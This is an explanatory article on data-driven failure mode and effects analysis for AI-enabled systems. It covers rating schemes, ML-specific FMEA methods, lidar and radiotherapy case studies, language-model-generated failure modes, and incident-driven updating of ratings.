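# Data-driven failure mode and effects analysis for AI-enabled systems

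## What failure mode and effects analysis is, and what AI components change

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for finding the weak points of a product or process before they cause harm. Engineers go through the system part by part or step by step, ask how each could fail to do its job, work out the consequences, and rate the risk. They record the answers in a table, which may run to hundreds of rows, and use it to decide what to fix first. The car industry requires FMEAs, and the military, hospitals and makers of medical products also use them.

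The rows of an FMEA table have traditionally come from experts in a meeting. In a data-driven FMEA, some of the rows, or the ratings beside them, come from records of how systems have behaved, such as incident reports, test results and simulated runs. Engineers disagree about how much of the table each source should supply. The question is harder for systems that contain machine learning, because a trained model learns its behaviour from examples, so an expert cannot read through its rules.

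### Origins, and two kinds of FMEA

Most accounts of FMEA begin with a US military procedure of 1949, but Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, found that authors disagree about the year and the organisation. The Reliability Analysis Center's *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993), a guide written under a US military contract, credits NASA. The best-known military version is the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), which covered all items of equipment but excluded software. The department cancelled it in 1998.

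A design FMEA examines how a product could fail, such as a seal leaking, while a process FMEA examines how manufacture and assembly could go wrong, such as a welding machine running at the wrong current. The engineering society SAE covers both in its standard for the car industry, *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2026). In machine learning, a design FMEA covers errors the finished model may make in use, and a process FMEA covers what may go wrong during its development, such as annotators labeling training images incorrectly. The self-driving truck company Torc has run a process FMEA on its own model development.

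### The worksheet, column by column

The German car industry association VDA sets out the method in seven steps in *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025). The team defines the scope, lists the system's elements, identifies each element's functions, and works out how each function could fail. It then rates the risks, chooses improvements, and writes up the results.

A car might use a machine-learning model to detect other vehicles in the point cloud from its lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Sometimes the model misses a vehicle. The table below shows how a team might record that failure, using invented entries and ratings.

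| Column | Entry for the lidar detector | What data could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Item and function | Vehicle detector; reports every vehicle in the lane ahead | Little; this comes from the design documents |
| Failure mode | Misses a stationary vehicle | Groups of similar misses in test recordings or incident reports |
| Cause | Spray from a wet road scatters the laser pulses, and few training recordings contain spray | Miss rates with and without spray |
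| Effect | No vehicle in the detector's output; the planning software treats the lane as clear; the car hits the vehicle | Simulated runs and crash reports |
| Severity | 9 | Injuries in comparable crashes, though the score remains a judgement |
| Current controls | Cleaning system for the lidar cover; replay of recorded drives before release | Test logs |
| Occurrence | 3 | The miss rate in spray, and how often the car meets spray |
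| Detection | 6 | The share of known misses that the replay tests catch |
| Risk priority number | 9 × 3 × 6 = 162 | Nothing further; it follows from the ratings |
| Action | Record more drives in spray; cross-check against radar | The same measurements, repeated after the change |

The Department of Defense defined a failure mode as "the manner by which a failure is observed". Its cause is the reason it happens, and its effect is the consequence, which analysts trace from the part to the next level of the system and then to the whole. These labels depend on which level the analyst is examining. For someone analysing the whole car, the failure mode is being on a collision course, caused by the failure to detect the other vehicle.

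Before any of this, the department wanted a written statement of what counts as a failure, in terms of performance and allowable limits. For example, a detector may produce a new output ten times a second, and a vehicle that is missing from one output and back in the next will seldom matter. From the same recordings, a team that counts every dropout will arrive at a very different occurrence rating from a team that counts only vehicles missed for a full second.

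The three ratings run from 1 to 10. For severity, 1 means nobody notices the effect and 10 can mean danger to a person without warning, so a stricter team would give the missed vehicle a 10. Occurrence rates how often the cause arises. Detection is easy to misread, because a high score means the failure is likely to escape notice.

In a design FMEA, "notice" refers to checks during development. The car industry has a supplement, FMEA for monitoring and system response (FMEA-MSR), that covers whether the car itself detects the miss on the road. The team rates how often the failure occurs in customer use and how well the vehicle monitors for it and responds. For a learned detector, this supplement is probably more informative than the design FMEA, since some misses will get through any amount of testing before release.

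The idea of filling the cells from data dates back to at least 1980, when the Department of Defense preferred reliability figures from tests on the specific equipment under identical conditions of use. If these were unavailable, analysts were to use a handbook of failure rates or experience with similar items. Where no failure rates existed, the Reliability Analysis Center told analysts to use their judgement to sort failures into levels from "frequent" to "extremely unlikely". It also warned that the resulting criticality numbers were subjective and useful only for relative comparison.

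### Why the risk priority number misleads

The risk priority number (RPN) is the product of the three ratings, so it lies between 1 and 1,000, and teams traditionally start with the failure modes that have the highest RPNs. Multiplying the ratings treats a severity of 8 as twice as bad as a 4, but the ratings are ranks, so an 8 is only known to be worse. Multiplication also lets a low rating in one column offset a high rating in another.

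Failures rated 9 × 2 × 4 and 3 × 6 × 4 (severity × occurrence × detection) both score 72. The first is rare but may kill someone, while the second is a frequent annoyance. In all, 24 combinations of ratings multiply to 72, with severities from 1 to 9.

In 2019 VDA and its American counterpart, the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), published a joint handbook that replaced the RPN with Action Priority, which ranks the urgency of action rather than the size of the risk. Instead of multiplying the three ratings, the team looks them up in a table that gives a priority of High, Medium or Low. The table gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence, and least to detection. According to *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022), a High priority means the team must improve the controls or record a strong justification for leaving them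 alone. For a Medium priority it should do one or the other, and a Low priority requires no action.

Action Priority separates some failures that have the same RPN. Failures rated 9 × 4 × 2 and 3 × 6 × 4 both have an RPN of 72, but the first is High and the second Low. Action Priority does not separate the earlier pair, however. The possibly fatal failure, rated 9 × 2 × 4, is also Low because of its occurrence rating of 2 and detection rating of 4, so action on it is not required. This result depends heavily on the judgment of whoever chose the occurrence rating.

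The lidar row, with severity 9, occurrence 3 and detection 6, comes out Medium. Raising occurrence to 4 or detection to 7 would make it High, and lowering detection to 4 would make it Low. Severity 10 would give the same results, because the table puts 9 and 10 in the same band. A measurement that corrects one rating by one point can therefore change what the team has to do.

Barsalou compared RPN and Action Priority on 10,000 simulated combinations of ratings. A team that acted on every RPN of 100 or more, a threshold some textbooks suggest, would act on 5,141 of them. Under Action Priority, 3,199 were High. Of those, 249 had an RPN below 100, so a team using the threshold would have missed them. Another 625 combinations were Low but had an RPN of 100 or more. The simulation used each rating from 1 to 10 equally often, which no real worksheet does, so the proportions will differ in practice.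 The 2021 edition of SAE's standard still allowed either method.

### What a learned component changes

FMEA was developed for hardware, whose parts wear out and break at rates that engineers can measure. Software does not wear out or break in this way. VDA counts AI models among the software that a risk analysis has to cover, and concedes that the current FMEA has "methodological limitations" for software. VDA also notes that FMEA does not guarantee a complete list of risks and does not cover system states that nobody specified or modelled.

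Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) argue in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that machine learning makes less difference than one might expect. They examined where machine learning would conflict with ISO 26262, the car industry's main functional safety standard, which mandates analyses such as FMEA. They began with faults, the defects that cause failures, and found that some faults thought to be specific to machine learning are ordinary. For example, if a neuron in a running network changes its connections at random, the program that runs the network has a bug. Other faults are specific to machine learning, such as those in the training set, the learning algorithm or the layout of the network.

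They then argued that any of these faults can only raise the finished component's error rate, and so produce one kind of failure, "an incorrect output for some input". Most software failures take that form, so the failure analysis of a learned component is no different from that of a programmed one, and the existing rules apply.

This seems right as a statement about form, and it explains why engineers can include a trained model in an FMEA. They treat it as a box with a function and ask how its output could be wrong. But this approach alone puts little useful information in the worksheet. A row that reads "detector gives a wrong output for some input" is true of every detector, so it doesn't show a design team what to fix. A useful row identifies the inputs or conditions for which the detector errs.

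Some arithmetic with invented figures shows how much depends on that. The overall miss rate of a detector is an average over conditions:

overall miss rate = sum over conditions of (share of encounters in that condition × miss rate in that condition)

Suppose 2% of the vehicles a car meets are in heavy spray, and its detector misses 12% of those and 0.1% of the rest. The overall miss rate is 0.02 × 0.12 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 0.34%, and vehicles in heavy spray account for about 70% of the misses. If the same car, with the same model, drives in a region where 20% of the vehicles it meets are in heavy spray, the overall miss rate rises to about 2.5%, more than seven times as high.

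VDA says that software has no reliable failure probabilities, but the developers of a trained model always have an estimated error rate, measured on test data. Salay and colleagues point out that this estimate guarantees little, because it is statistical and even a correct figure may not match the error rate seen over a finite period of use. The training set is necessarily incomplete, and it may have the fewest examples of the cases that matter for safety, since these are often rare. Retraining can also yield a structurally different model, which makes it hard to reuse an earlier safety assessment. A team that retrains its lidar detector would be unwise to carry over the 3 and the 6 without re-examining them.

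Salay and colleagues raise two further difficulties for the worksheet. Recording "incorrect output" requires a specification to compare the output with, and perception may never have a complete one, because nobody can write rules that settle what a pedestrian looks like. Harm can also occur without a wrong output. A driver who trusts a steering assistant too much may stop watching the road, even if the assistant is working as designed. They wanted ISO 26262 to widen its definition of a hazard to include such cases.

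### Harm without a fault

A second standard, ISO 21448, covers this kind of harm under the name safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. Even when nothing is broken, the specification may leave something out, or a component built to the specification may not perform well enough.

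Two terms from this field help describe how AI components fail. A performance limitation is a shortfall in what a component can do even when nothing in it is broken. A triggering condition is a circumstance that turns the limitation into hazardous behaviour. In the lidar row, the limitation is the model's weakness on sparse or scattered point clouds, and the triggering condition is spray. An ordinary worksheet lists both under "cause", but separating them is useful because they have different remedies. Developers can retrain the model to reduce the limitation, and they can have the car slow down or hand over control when it encounters the condition. ISO 21448 requires developers to identify both.

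The division between the two standards is clearest for sensors. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a catalogue of problems with a car's outward-facing sensors, assigns hardware, calibration and software faults, such as a light detector losing sensitivity, mainly to ISO 26262. It assigns scattering by airborne droplets or dust to SOTIF. Some cases involve both, as when a cracked lens lets in moisture, which then condenses. An FMEA tends to handle such combinations badly, because analysts normally treat each failure as the only one in the system.

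The same split can appear within a single analysis. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), the fault tree for a warning function contains one event for random hardware failure and another for insufficient performance of a learned sign detector. The detector can either confirm a sign that is not there (a false positive) or fail to confirm one that is (a false negative). The top event, "warning malfunctions", does not distinguish a dead circuit from a model that is weak in poor light, although the two require quite different evidence.

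The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as road types, weather and speeds. It limits which failure modes the team has to look for. The team has to consider spray, for example, if the domain includes motorways in rain. If the domain excludes snow, the team need not analyse how the detector performs in snow, but it does need a row for the failure to recognise that snow has begun.

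A good result under one condition inside the domain may not carry over to another. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which concerns lidar detectors of this kind, reviews earlier work on setting performance targets under ISO 21448 and finds none that examined whether a target met under one condition is also met under another. A single occurrence rating for "misses a vehicle" is therefore hard to defend in an FMEA. The team has to find out which triggering conditions affect the rating and give each of them its own row.

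### Three kinds of data

Field data are records from real use: incident and near-miss reports, logs, complaints, repairs and recalls. They can reveal failures that nobody foresaw and their actual consequences, but not misses that nobody noticed or reported. They are available only once the system, or a similar one, is in use.

Test data are labelled recordings or cases that engineers use to compare a model's outputs with the truth. Engineers can calculate a miss rate for every condition that is present and labelled in the data, but not for conditions that are absent. The data also do not show whether a given miss would have led to a crash.

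Simulation data come from running the system, or a model of it, in an artificial environment. Engineers can create rare and dangerous situations on demand and follow a missed vehicle through to the impact, but simulation cannot show how often such situations arise on real roads, and simulated spray may not scatter a laser pulse as real spray does. For example, *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) turns triggering conditions such as clutter, narrow passages and blocked views into layouts in a 3D engine. Whenever the navigation software breaks a safety boundary in a layout, the method flags an "unknown" unsafe scenario and saves the layout so that engineers can run it again. However, the layouts consist of objects at coordinates, so they would not include spray unless somebody had already thought to add it.

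## The case for analysis led by experts

Test and simulation data cover only the conditions that somebody thought to include, and field records become available only after people are exposed to the risk. Engineers who want experts to lead the analysis therefore argue that a team should work out how a system could fail while the design is still easy to change, and use data to correct the worksheet later.

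Severity is hard to get from data at any stage. The worst failures tend to be rare, and a team has to rate the severity of hitting a stationary vehicle before any of its cars has done so. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, would prefer ratings based on data, but note that robust data on failure probabilities and severity often do not exist. They worked through an imaging workflow in which a model might mark tumours on a scan. Knowing nothing about the model's robustness, they assumed it was poor, and rated this failure mode 3 for occurrence, 8 for severity and 10 for detection, an RPN of 240. A hardware failure scored 5, and an input of the wrong kind scored 30. They warn against reusing these numbers in a real FMEA, but a clinic can use the ranking to decide where to put its checks before it has any measurements.

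Output data also reveal little about the causes of failures. A team that measures a 12% miss rate in spray learns that its detector is weak there, but not why. The drivers who collected the training data may have stayed home on wet days, or annotators may have skipped the messy frames. To find out, someone has to examine how the team built the model.

### Model development as a process that can fail

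In April 2025, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues presented a method for this in *Introducing The ML FMEA*. Most of them work at the self-driving truck company Torc, and Seifert works at the testing and certification company TÜV Rheinland. They noticed that standards such as ISO 21448 call for rigour in developing machine learning but do not prescribe a technique. Their method, the ML FMEA, adapts the process FMEA from manufacturing and treats a trained model as the product of an eleven-step production line.

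The team requests and collects data, loads it into one store, then validates and preprocesses it. Next, the team trains, tunes and analyses the model, deploys it on the target hardware, validates it again, and analyses feedback from use. The method lists possible failures and known mitigations for each step. The table gives the entries for two steps.

| Step | What can go wrong | Suggested mitigation |
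|---|---|---|
| Collect data | The data are incomplete, so the training set is too | Sample a wide variety of situations, including rare ones |
| Collect data | Data collected by hand are wrong or do not match the request | Automate collection and monitor it for anomalies |
| Collect data | Collection takes so long that the data are out of date, for instance because the season has changed | Specify the place, season, time of day or weather for collection |
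| Validate data | Corrupt data reach the training set | Check the data against a schema, which defines the expected structure and types |
| Validate data | Unnoticed anomalies bias the model | Search automatically for outliers, missing values and duplicates |
| Validate data | Nobody validates the data, and unsuitable recordings get through | Monitor data quality continuously and set up alerts |

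For the lidar detector, the first row should prompt someone to ask whether the recorded drives include heavy spray. A less obvious problem can arise in the validation step. Schmitt and colleagues recommend comparing sensor readings with a stored baseline to catch dust or moisture on the sensor. Suppose engineers set this check to discard any recording that departs too far from the baseline. A drive through heavy spray could look like a drive with a dirty sensor, and the check would discard it. If the same check also cleans the test set, the detector's measured miss rate will be misleadingly low, because hardly any spray is left in the test. An engineer who walks through the pipeline can spot this, but one who sees only the test results probably can't. This example is invented, but it shows why engineers need to examine the process as well as the output data.

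The method comes with a free template in which the pipeline steps, failure modes, causes and current best practices are already filled in. The team adds its own ratings. Guide words help generate the rows. For preprocessing, the word "missing" leads to the failure mode "insufficient data preprocessing". The cause is poor handling of missing values, and the control is standard cleaning procedures. "Incorrect" and "too little" lead to other causes of the same failure mode.

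Some of the pairings are weak. The paper suggests automatic tuning of the model's settings as a remedy for choosing the wrong algorithm, but tuning would still leave the team with the wrong algorithm. In Torc's *The ML FMEA Virtual Event* (2025), Schmitt offered a better remedy, training two or three candidate models in the same way and comparing them. The paper also suggests data quality checks as a remedy for delays in ingesting data, but these checks will not reduce the delays. A team that copies the template without debating it would have the same gaps in its own analysis.

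The 2025 pipeline also had no separate step for labelling, although wrong labels are among the best-known causes of poor model performance. *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) adds a step for constructing the ground truth and a "Step Zero" that defines the problem and analyses hazards at the level of the whole system. It also introduces new rating criteria, because the ordinary ones had proved ambiguous for machine learning, and illustrates the additions with an autonomous vehicle and a humanoid robot. The revision suggests that the method improves with use, but it also shows that six specialists can leave out a whole stage of the work when they list failures from memory.

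The ML FMEA rests on the premise, stated by Schmitt at the event, that a quality process will give a quality model. This is plausible as a tendency, but a careful team can still produce a model that fails in a condition nobody considered. The 2025 paper left a proof of concept to future work. A proper test of the premise would compare models from teams that used the method with models from similar teams that did not.

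### Classifying failures in advance

Experts can start from a standard list of ways in which any function can fail. The AIAG and VDA handbook lists seven: a function can be missing, partial, intermittent, degraded (it worsens over time), delayed, unintended (it acts when it should not) or exceeding (it goes beyond its limit). *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems* (Campean, Yildirim and colleagues, 2024) adapted the list to systems with AI components and added an eighth category, early function.

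Their main idea is that the type of output determines which categories apply. A continuous output, such as a distance, can be too high or drift over time. A categorical output is either right or wrong, so "degraded" and "exceeding" don't apply, and a wrong category counts as partial function. They tried this on a cruise control that reads speed-limit signs and adjusts the car's speed. The sign reader reports the speed limit, which they treat as categorical, and the distance to the sign, which is continuous. The reader can overestimate the distance while reading the limit correctly, so the team analyses the two outputs separately. The timing categories also apply, because the reader must finish processing each image before the next arrives.

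The analysis requires no camera, model or architecture, so a team can do it in the first week of a project, which is an advantage over any method that needs data. The categories are coarse, though. Misreading a speed limit of 50 as 60 or as 120 counts as "partial function" in both cases, yet the two errors differ a good deal in severity. The categories also describe the form of the error but not the conditions that produce it, so someone still has to think of low sun or a half-hidden sign.

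The case study is also a weak test of whether the analysis can predict failures. Campean and colleagues already knew from drivers' complaints that real versions of this feature brake harshly for speed limits that do not apply and miss relevant signs. They showed that known failures can fit the categories, which is easier than predicting new ones.

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) describes how a problem in development, such as a gap in the training data, can lead to a failure. The problem leaves the machine-learning model with a performance limitation, or insufficiency. A triggering condition in the input exposes the limitation, and the model makes an error. The error becomes a failure only if later processing does not compensate for it and the system can act unsafely. For the lidar detector, too few recordings of spray could make it weak on scattered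 points, causing it to miss a vehicle on a wet road. If the tracking software retains the vehicle for the next half second, the error may not become a failure.

Burton used the model to draw up an FMEA-like table for a pedestrian detector. One row traces missed pedestrians to a lack of robustness, meaning that small changes in the image disrupt the network's output. The remedy during development is adversarial training, which uses deliberately disturbed images. Another row traces misses to poor generalisation, for which the remedies are a balanced training set and, once the car is on the road, a comparison with other sensors. For pedestrians that the detector assigns to the wrong class, the table lists no safeguard for when the car is on the road, so developers have to deal with that error before release. An engineer can learn this from the table without running the detector.

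He also explains why a measured failure rate cannot do the job alone. He describes safety as a contract: whenever an input meets certain assumptions A, such as a pedestrian within a given range, the output must meet certain guarantees G. The measured failure rate is then

failure rate = (tested inputs that meet A but whose outputs break G) ÷ (tested inputs that meet A)

This formula counts every tested input equally, but the failure rate on the road depends on how often each condition arises, which nobody can fully describe. The lower the failure rate a developer has to demonstrate, the more exact the estimate must be, and Burton thinks this requires understanding the causes and distribution of the errors. He wants engineers to propose the causal links and then check them against measured correlations, rather than rely on expert judgment alone.

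### The Radiation Planning Assistant

The most complete record of experts analyzing one AI system comes from MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, which developed the Radiation Planning Assistant to plan radiotherapy automatically for clinics that are short of specialists. A clinic uploads a CT scan and a prescription. The software outlines the organs and the target, works out the beams, and returns a plan for a physician to review.

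*A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment* (Kisling, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) analysed an early version that planned a four-beam treatment for cervical cancer. Three physicists and a radiation oncologist divided the workflow into 30 steps, and the physicists found 68 failure modes with 113 causes. Six physicists at four centres in South Africa and Botswana then compared the list with their own practice and found no substantial discrepancies.

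The physicists gave the highest score, an RPN of 504, to a failure to find the isocentre, the point at which the beams are aimed. The software locates it from markers on the patient's skin, and other objects on the skin can cause errors. The physicists rated this cause 7 for occurrence, 9 for severity and 8 for detection. They gave an RPN of 300 to a physician's failure to review the plan thoroughly. Tests of the software's output would never reveal this failure, which can happen even when the software works perfectly.

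The team used data where it could. It had run the software on about 500 CT scans, so an algorithm failure that occurred twice received an occurrence rating of 6, which means a rate below 0.5%. But most of the failures on the list never appeared in those tests, so the physicists estimated those failures' ratings from experience.

The tests were too small to support the lowest occurrence rating. If a failure never occurs in 500 independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. An occurrence rating of 1 means a rate below 0.01%, and the team would have needed about 30,000 scans without a failure to demonstrate that. Experts therefore had to fill these cells, and the data could not show whether they were right.

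Nealon, Balter and colleagues (2021), in *Curbing the Errors From Automated Tools Based On An FMEA*, repeated the exercise for the clinical use of the whole tool, with a larger team that included therapists, physicians and software developers. They listed 290 failure modes, of which 164 can also occur in manual planning and 126 are unique to the automated workflow. Much of the increase from the first team's 68 comes from the wider scope, so the difference does not show how many failures that team missed. According to *Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy*, the largest group of failure modes concerned the steps in which people edit, review and upload the outlines. Automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated result too readily, was among the causes of the ten highest-ranked failures.

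The work took twenty meetings of 90 minutes each. This demand on experts' time is one reason why Younus, Kabir and colleagues (2025), in a review of newer approaches, call manual, expert-dependent FMEA increasingly inadequate for complex systems. The meetings did lead Nealon and colleagues to act on the 21 failure modes with an RPN above their threshold of 125, for example by removing unnecessary inputs from the interface and improving the training. The mean RPN then fell from 56.3 to 33.7 and the maximum from 486 to 288. They conclude that FMEA is an effective way to reduce risk. The lower RPNs show that the experts believed the risk had fallen, which is weaker evidence than a fall in errors would be.

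### Testing the experts' ratings

Two later experiments on the same software tested some of these beliefs. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, Nealon, Douglas and colleagues (2023) planted hazards from the FMEA in mock cases to see whether clinical staff would notice them. One was a prescription form that listed the wrong lymph nodes for a patient with head and neck cancer. The experts had rated it 5 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 2 for detection. The detection score meant they expected staff to catch it almost every time, but two of the first four residents missed it.

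On the scale these studies use, a detection rating of 10 means that a failure has more than a 20% chance of going unnoticed. Replacing the 2 with a 10 would raise the row's RPN from 40 to 200, above the threshold for action. Four residents is a very small sample, and a later check might have caught the error, so 10 may be too high, but 2 looks much too low. After the developers rearranged the form, five new residents all caught the error.

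Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, tested the experts' worry about inadequate review. Five physicists each checked 20 automatically generated plans for prostate cancer, five of which contained planted mistakes. Some had the wrong dose, and the physicists caught most of those. Others had the wrong margin, the extra band around the target that allows for movement and imprecise positioning. Two physicists never checked the margins. The other three caught every wrong margin but also flagged many correct ones, passing only 13% to 63% of the correct cases.

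Output data can hide causes such as the margin error. Each plan met its dose targets when the team assessed it against the margin the user had entered. When the team assessed the plans against the correct margin, the median dose reaching 98% of the prostate target fell from 59.0 to 56.2 gray, below the required 57. An automatic check of each plan against its own target would have passed these plans.

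These experiments support the experts' lists more than their scores. The experts were right that review was a weak point, and without their list nobody would have known which errors to plant. They were less good at judging how often reviewers would notice a particular error. This matters for any analysis that relies on human review as a safeguard. Mercolli and colleagues, for instance, point out that a wrong model output harms a patient only if the physicians also fail to recognise it, so strong review could compensate for an unreliable model. That reasoning is sound, but Court's results suggest that a clinic should measure how well its reviewers catch errors before it lowers a rating on the strength of their review.

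### Failure modes proposed by language models

Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, tested whether language models could identify failures that the earlier studies of the planner had missed. Physicists, engineers and software developers each chose one of four models, including ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and prompted it as they liked, and some gave it the user manual. The models produced 190 candidate failures. The team rejected 44 as meaningless or irrelevant and removed 67 duplicates, leaving 79 that it counted as new.

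The experts then scored the 79 without consulting the models' own scores, and put three above the threshold of 125:

- A user skips a quality check in the belief that the software or a colleague has done it (RPN 360).
- Staff silently leave responsibility to others (256).
- Nobody has the job of validating the outlines (192).

How new these are is debatable. The 2019 study already listed a missing plan review, and the later expert study listed "necessary physics QA not performed". Nair and colleagues reply that the cause differs: excessive trust in the software in the earlier entry, and confusion about roles in theirs. That makes theirs a new cause of a known failure more than a newly discovered failure. The distinction is still fair in an FMEA, because a clinic would fix confused roles by assigning the task to a named person, which would do little about excessive trust.

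The models' mean RPN was 110, against 36 from the experts, mainly because the models gave higher scores for severity (7.3 against 4.1) and detection (5.4 against 2.8). Part of the gap comes from the method, since the team kept the higher RPN whenever two models proposed the same failure with different scores. The difference in ranking is more worrying. Nair and colleagues report a concordance index of 0.53, which means that the models and the experts agreed on which of two failure modes was riskier about 53% of the time. That is close to the 50% expected by chance, though they call it modest agreement. A clinic that used the models' ratings to decide what to fix first would have chosen priorities almost unrelated to the experts'.

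The models generated the 79 entries without any observations of the planner in clinical use. Their training data may well have included published risk analyses and accident reports, so the entries can reflect other people's experience. But nobody can trace a given entry back to an event, as one could if a model had drawn it from incident reports. The team also collected more expert opinion by showing the ten highest-ranked entries to two groups of users in South Africa. The users found several entries plausible, though they had not met most of them in practice and thought their local safeguards made many unlikely. Newer models would probably produce a better list and might score it more sensibly, but their entries would still not be based on observations of the planner.

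In the study, experts agreed that three further items deserved action even after thirty hours of meetings and 290 entries, so the earlier list was incomplete by their own standard. It is less clear that the language models were responsible for the additions. People who knew the planner well steered the models through repeated prompts, and no comparison group spent the same time thinking without a model. A new team starting from scratch might have found just as many.

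Such a list is best used to decide what to test next. A hospital could examine "responsibility silently deferred to others" much as Court examined the margins, by planting an error in a plan and passing the plan through a full team whose members each have reason to think someone else has checked it.

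## The case for learning failure modes from field records

Nobody could trace the failures that language models proposed for the Radiation Planning Assistant to an event in a clinic. Engineers who favour field records start with the events and add a row to the analysis table when something has gone wrong or nearly has. They expect real use to reveal failures that nobody in the analysis meeting imagined. They can also count how often each recorded failure happens instead of guessing.

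*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that government monitoring in other fields yields reports of malfunctions, near misses and "other unforeseen hazards". Such reports matter most for new products. Younus and colleagues point out that listing failure modes is speculative for a system without a failure history, and a newly trained model has none. They add that companies often treat the finished FMEA as a compliance exercise and so don't keep it up to date with the design.

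Industry has long had a procedure for learning from failures in use. In 1985 the US government introduced the failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS) for the Navy and other defence agencies. Staff record each failure on a standard form, and engineers look for the root cause, make a correction and verify that it prevents a recurrence. FRACAS can run without an FMEA, but the two work well together. The failure history supplies causes and counts for the FMEA worksheet, which lists known failures that staff can choose from when they fill in the form.

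### A reporting loop in a radiotherapy clinic

*Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* (Kornek, Lotter and colleagues, 2024) describes how the university hospital in Erlangen, Germany, connected incident reporting to FMEA. Staff can report an incident from a workstation or handheld device without logging in. For each treatment step, the screen shows a button for every failure mode the FMEA lists for that step, and one for a new issue. The reporter presses a button, adds a description if they like, and classifies the incident as an adverse event, a near miss or an inconvenience.

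A report that matches a listed failure mode adds to that mode's count. If a report describes something new, a physicist trained in FMEA first checks whether it could lead to unintended radiation exposure, then works backwards from the incident to the failure modes that could have contributed to it and suggests ratings. People from several professions then meet to review the failure modes and ratings, and the new modes become buttons on the screen.

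The suggested severity is that of the worst case, whatever happened this time. Detection depends on the checks already in place. For example, the hospital assumes that a check by a second person misses 10% of errors, which gives a rating of 7. Occurrence depends on how long the failure took to turn up:

estimated rate ∝ 1 ÷ (days since launch × share of errors that the checks catch)

If a failure first appears on day 300 and the checks catch 90% of such errors, the estimated rate is about one failure every 270 days. But with only one event, the true rate could be nearly four times as high or about a fortieth as high at 95% confidence, so reviewers still have to judge how often to expect the failure.

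Between September 2022 and December 2023, staff submitted 304 reports: 6 adverse events, 32 near misses and 266 inconveniences. Of these, 133 were relevant to the FMEA, which began with 23 failure modes. Staff reported 11 of these modes, in 91 reports, and never reported the other 12. The other 42 relevant reports led to 16 additions to the list. The original list had covered five of the six adverse events but only 17 of the 31 relevant near misses.

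The new failure modes were about as serious as the old ones, with no significant difference in RPN. Two of the three most frequently reported failures were missing from the original list. The table shows four of the additions.

| Added failure mode | Cause | Severity × occurrence × detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second record created for a patient treated before | An administrator mistypes the details, does not find the old record and makes another | 8 × 5 × 8 | 320 |
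| Target outlined incorrectly | The oncologist departs from the prescription through a mishap or miscommunication | 8 × 3 × 8 | 192 |
| Healthy tissue outlined as a tumour target | A deep-learning model mistakes unhealthy normal tissue for a tumour | 8 × 2 × 7 | 112 |
| Beam stays enabled too long between patients | The system that checks the patient's identity refreshes too slowly | 5 × 1 × 6 | 30 |

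In the third row, a model that the hospital was using for research marked a metastasis on a follow-up scan, although doctors had already treated it and brought it under control. The hospital advises double-checking every metastasis the model detects, so that nobody irradiates a treated one again. A team of experts would probably have listed "model outlines healthy tissue" without any report, but they might not have thought of follow-up scans of treated patients. Developers can use that detail to decide which scans to add to the training and test sets.

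The growth from 23 failure modes to 39 is less impressive than it looks, because the original list was short. The team that analysed the Radiation Planning Assistant listed 290, and a longer set of meetings in Erlangen might have produced some of the 16 additions. The additions also depended a good deal on expertise, because the reports described incidents and a physicist had to work out which failures had caused them.

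Of the 133 relevant reports, 94% had information about the failure mode, but only 49% had information about the cause and 30% about the effect. Missing causes make it harder to choose a remedy. If a reporter writes only that the model outlined the wrong tissue, the team cannot tell whether to retrain the model or change the scans it receives.

### Testing an occurrence rating against a count

Kornek and colleagues also used the reports to test the experts' occurrence ratings. A team that compares the count with the expected number every week will eventually see a high count by chance. Kornek and colleagues therefore used Abraham Wald's 1945 sequential probability ratio test, which lets a team check as often as it likes while keeping the risk of a wrong decision close to a chosen level.

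The test compares two rates. One, λ0, is the rate implied by the experts' rating, and the other, λ1, is the rate implied by the next rating up. If reports arrive independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of n reports in time t follows the Poisson distribution:

P(n) = (λt)ⁿ e^(−λt) ÷ n!

Dividing the probability under λ1 by the probability under λ0 cancels tⁿ and n!, and taking the logarithm leaves

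log-likelihood ratio = n ln(λ1/λ0) − (λ1 − λ0)t

Each report raises this number by ln(λ1/λ0), and each passing day lowers it by λ1 − λ0. The team raises the rating if the number reaches ln((1 − β)/α), keeps it if the number falls to ln(β/(1 − α)), and otherwise continues counting reports. Here α is the risk of raising a rating that was right, and β is the risk of keeping one that was too low. The hospital set both to 0.10, so the bounds are ln 9 and −ln 9, or about 2.20 and −2.20.

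Suppose the experts' rating means 0.01 failures a day and the next rating means 0.02 (both rates are invented). With n failure reports after 300 days, the log-likelihood ratio is 0.693n − 3. The team raises the rating if there are eight reports, which give a ratio of 2.55, but not if there are seven, which give 1.85.

This test finds errors slowly. If the true rate were 0.02, the team would expect six reports in 300 days and would need about 15 months on average to reach a decision. For a failure that experts expect once a year but that happens twice a year, the average is about four and a half years. The test therefore works best for frequent failures, which tend to be less serious.

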